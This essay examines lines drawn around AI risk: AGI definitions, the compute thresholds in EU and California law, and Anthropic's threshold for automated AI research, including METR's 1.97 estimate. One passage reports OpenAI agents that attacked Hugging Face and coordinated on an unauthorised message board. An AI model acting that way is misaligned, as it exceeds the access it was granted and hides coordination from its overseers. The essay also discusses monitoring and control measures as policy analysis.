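| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, extinction is more likely than not within a century, although no year is more dangerous than any other. If people could instead recover from a disaster, and it had a 1% chance of starting each year and a 10% chance of ending each year once it had started, the world would spend about 9% of its time in that condition in the long run. If the chance of recovery fell to 1% a year, the share would rise to half, and if recovery were impossible, it would approach 100%.

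Gradual disempowerment could be permanent even if society has no tipping point, as long as people who lose control have no way to regain it. Extinction is permanent, but that doesn't show that AI becomes dangerous at some threshold. Two outcomes can differ in kind even if their causes differ only in degree, or not at all.

A constant risk makes extinction almost certain eventually, but a falling one may not. If the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% of its value each year, the chance that extinction ever happens is about 39%.

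## AGI, compute limits and company thresholds as lines set by definition

When a risk rises gradually, or stays the same every year, no moment is the obvious one for a government or a company to act, so people who want to act have to choose one. A law about powerful AI has to say which systems count as powerful, and a company that promises extra precautions has to say when they begin. These lines are conventions, like the age of majority, and an AI that crosses one need not change at all.

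### What counts as AGI

In 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The forecasting site Metaculus has a much narrower test for what it calls human-machine intelligence parity, based on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. According to *AGI is Here*, an online essay with a looser standard, current models are general enough to count as "minimum viable AGI", even though they lack much of what people expected of AGI, such as fully solved continuous learning and robot bodies.

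An AI could reach parity by passing Metaculus's exam but fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI because people still did most of the world's nursing, building and driving. *AGI is Here* accepts that the AGI label might have fitted earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI released GPT-5, but applying it from an earlier date wouldn't change what those models could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that AGI, however it is defined, is not an event that people should plan around. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and the weapon soon changed world politics. But when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the two groups had different kinds of work in mind.

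They also think each kind of definition fails for a different reason. OpenAI's describes the state of the world more than it describes a machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, and no laboratory test can settle that. People could therefore tell that AI had met the definition only after it had spread through the economy. Definitions based on exam scores can be checked at once, but developers can raise the scores without building anything more useful. A third kind requires that a system really understand and reason as people do, which researchers can't observe directly.

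Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to expect no sudden effects from AGI. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to change the economy because businesses had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and they expect the same of AI. They also argue that the danger depends on an AI's power to change the world, which they distinguish from its capability to solve problems. People can decide whether an AI that proves theorems also gets the power to order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why companies would suddenly stop supervising AI when it reached a level labelled AGI.

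The best reply accepts most of this and points to a more specific ability, that of designing AI systems as well as their current designers do. An AI with this ability would strengthen the feedback loop in AI research, whether or not anyone called it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such a loop might cause "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early-warning systems for it. They add that AGI could arrive long before the loop takes off, or long after. Burtsev's result supports them on this point because it doesn't tie self-amplification to any particular level of capability. But their concession is hard to reconcile with the claim in their subtitle that no capability threshold will have sudden effects.

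Their point about power is also weaker than it was in 2025. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on an unauthorised message board, so a capable system can acquire some power without permission. This is a reason to monitor what agents can do and what they can access, but it doesn't make "AGI" a more useful dividing line.

A great deal of money once depended on what OpenAI and Microsoft counted as AGI. Under their early agreements, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test of whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, they replaced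 the clause on 27 April 2026 with a fixed date, 2032. The date is unrelated to what AI can do, but the companies will not have to argue about whether it has been reached.

### Counting operations

Legislators want a line they can apply before a model is in use, and several have based it on computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

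California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above that line must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

Compute has practical advantages as a measure. Developers plan it before training starts and keep records of it, because they pay for it. It is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it generally do better. Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because reaching them is expensive. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then take about seven million chip-hours and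 cost $14 million, and reaching 10²⁶ would cost $140 million.

Still, a model does not change abruptly when its training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations. A developer who stops 1% short of the limit avoids the presumption and, according to the relationship Cunningham and colleagues found, loses only about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A worse problem is that the limits stay fixed while the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls. The table shows how much compute it would take to reproduce a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, at two of the rates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues discuss.

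| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

At the slower rate, an ability that today requires a model at California's limit would be possible in a model below the European limit in just over two years. At the faster rate, this would take one year. Companies also keep buying more chips, so more models exceed each limit, including some that people now consider ordinary. As a result, a fixed limit can stop covering the kind of model that worried legislators when they chose it, while applying to others that worry nobody.

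Training compute also leaves out some sources of ability. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. A model can also use more computing power after its release by reasoning for longer about a question, and neither limit covers that reasoning.

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year from 2027. Lowering the thresholds would keep up with gains in efficiency, but would also cover more developers whose models are harmless. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would measure the right thing, but it can only be done once a model exists and only covers abilities the testers have thought of.

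The European law deals with this fairly well by treating compute as a reason to look more closely. A developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The threshold therefore only has to pick out most of the systems worth examining, and doesn't have to mark a real change in the model.

### Anthropic's line at double speed

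Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a line that concerns the danger more directly. One threshold in the current version, which took effect on 8 July, covers AI that automates AI research. A company with such AI could quickly develop all the other dangerous abilities the policy lists.

The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the previous rate. It compares the new rate both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather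 than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in a single year. The policy warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input may not double the progress.

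Once it crosses the line, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or machines. It would also test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to them on its own. It promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

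The last condition in the definition, about even greater acceleration, refers to a feedback loop, which has a critical point. But a steady feedback gain of one half, well below that point, is enough to double the pace of AI research. No one has identified anything that changes in AI research when its pace exactly doubles.

### From "less than two" to "met"

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it, which relied partly on a small staff survey. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

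Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes an updated threshold for AI research. Its public version acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Webull carried a news report that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because models had begun to score so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered further improvement.

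The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to that version and published its response in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Brinsa gives the same number, says it came from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and adds that METR thought "roughly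 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so its next statements appeared in filings for investors. Zinner compares three versions of the same paragraph. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, but it based this on how fast its research was moving and how capable it expected later models to be, not on evidence from the models it already had.

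The day before, Anthropic had said in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Cotra had concluded from METR's measured speed-up on 6 November that Anthropic had already met the threshold, so three different answers appeared within five days.

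Outsiders can't check the determination. METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and Zinner points out that the company didn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

### A heap with a number on it

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. At double the old pace, Anthropic makes two years' progress in 12 months, and at 1.97 times it needs less than six days longer. In the policy's own example, effective compute would grow 76-fold in a year at the slower pace instead of 81-fold. Any safety team adequately prepared for one pace would also be adequately prepared for the other.

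This is the sorites problem in practice. If a company isn't accelerating dramatically at 1.5 times its old pace, it is hard to believe that another hundredth makes the difference, or the hundredth after that. Anthropic avoided the puzzle by defining "dramatic" as double, as a regulator might define a heap as 10,000 grains. But the definition contains other vague words, so somebody still has to decide which AI contributions were "significant" before the acceleration, whether much of the doubling is "plausibly" due to automation, and whether further acceleration is "likely". Supervaluationists would say that a fivefold pace due to AI meets the threshold on every reasonable reading of these words, that an unchanged pace meets it on none, and that 1.97 meets it on some.

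Better measurement could only partly help. The line at two falls well inside the margin of error of METR's later estimate of the speed-up, so benchmark scores can't show which side of it the company was on. Even a perfect measurement of the speed-up wouldn't settle how much of it was due to AI. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said after METR's assessment that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

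### Why draw a line anyway

The sorites problem is an argument for drawing lines. Edgington's dieter is right that one more chocolate never matters, and for that reason does better with a rule of two a day than with a fresh decision each time. Similarly, a company that releases a slightly stronger model every few weeks can reasonably say each time that the new model is hardly riskier than the last. If the company chose a line earlier, before it knew which model would reach that line or how much money a delay would cost, it has to stop and decide at some point.

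Outsiders can also check a definite line more easily than a promise to be careful. METR could dispute Anthropic's August statement because the company had named a specific factor. If the policy had mentioned only "rapid" progress, there would have been no figure of 1.97 to report, and investors might never have read about the threshold.

A conventional line can also provide a margin before a real threshold whose position nobody knows. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gain of Anthropic's research loop rises by 0.1 every six months. A line at double speed, or a gain of 0.5, leaves two and a half years before the loop reaches the critical point. A line at five times the old speed, or a gain of 0.8, leaves one year. If securing a laboratory against the most capable attackers takes 18 months, only the lower line gives enough time. Doubling need not mark any real change in the loop for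 the line to be useful. The line has to be low enough to leave time for the response, and high enough that the company doesn't spend heavily on securing a loop that was going to level off at 0.3.

The words "or expect" serve the same purpose. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for a measured doubling will act late. Zinner defends the clause for this reason but notes that it makes the decision depend on forecasts. Anthropic's readers have to trust those forecasts, whereas METR could at least examine the data on past progress.

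How much a threshold commits a company depends on what the company must do after crossing it. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Since February, the firmest measures have been recommendations for the industry. Anthropic announced in November that it had met a threshold, and then said it was still evaluating the implications.

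### What lines cost

People who have drawn a line tend to argue about which side of it they are on, even when that hardly matters. Mowshowitz recounts that published estimates of Anthropic's AI research speed-up rose over the autumn from at least 1.5 to about 1.9. Either figure means the company's research is moving much faster than before. "Less than a factor of 2" was a fair summary of both, but it could reassure a reader who didn't know how close the estimate was to 2.

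Whoever sets a line by definition can usually change it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Like the current policy, a version in force in 2025 set the line at two years' progress in one year, but it used average progress between 2018 and 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic estimated that average at 35-fold a year, so the line was a gain of about a thousandfold. On the current policy's illustrative baseline the line is 81-fold, so the new definition may well be easier to meet. Changing a definition isn't necessarily a retreat, and a line based on a poor measure should be changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the company openly warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

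A company's change to a threshold deserves more suspicion when the company is close to reaching it, because by then it knows what it would have to give up to keep the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to rewrite any threshold that they cross without visible harm. That would be a mistake if the threshold was meant to include a safety margin, because crossing it once without harm reveals very little about where the danger begins.

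Perhaps the most serious problem with a line is that it can make everything below it look safe. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations falls outside the European presumption, but it may be more dangerous than an older, less efficient model trained with twice as many. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report in which Anthropic placed itself below its threshold also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That risk comes from what models do with the access they have, and it can grow while the pace of research stays the same.

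Using several smaller thresholds would reduce some of these problems. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions. If a company began logging its AI development when the pace reached 1.25 times the old one, brought in outside reviewers at 1.5 times and finished its security work by 2 times, a dispute over a pace of 1.97 would affect only the security work.
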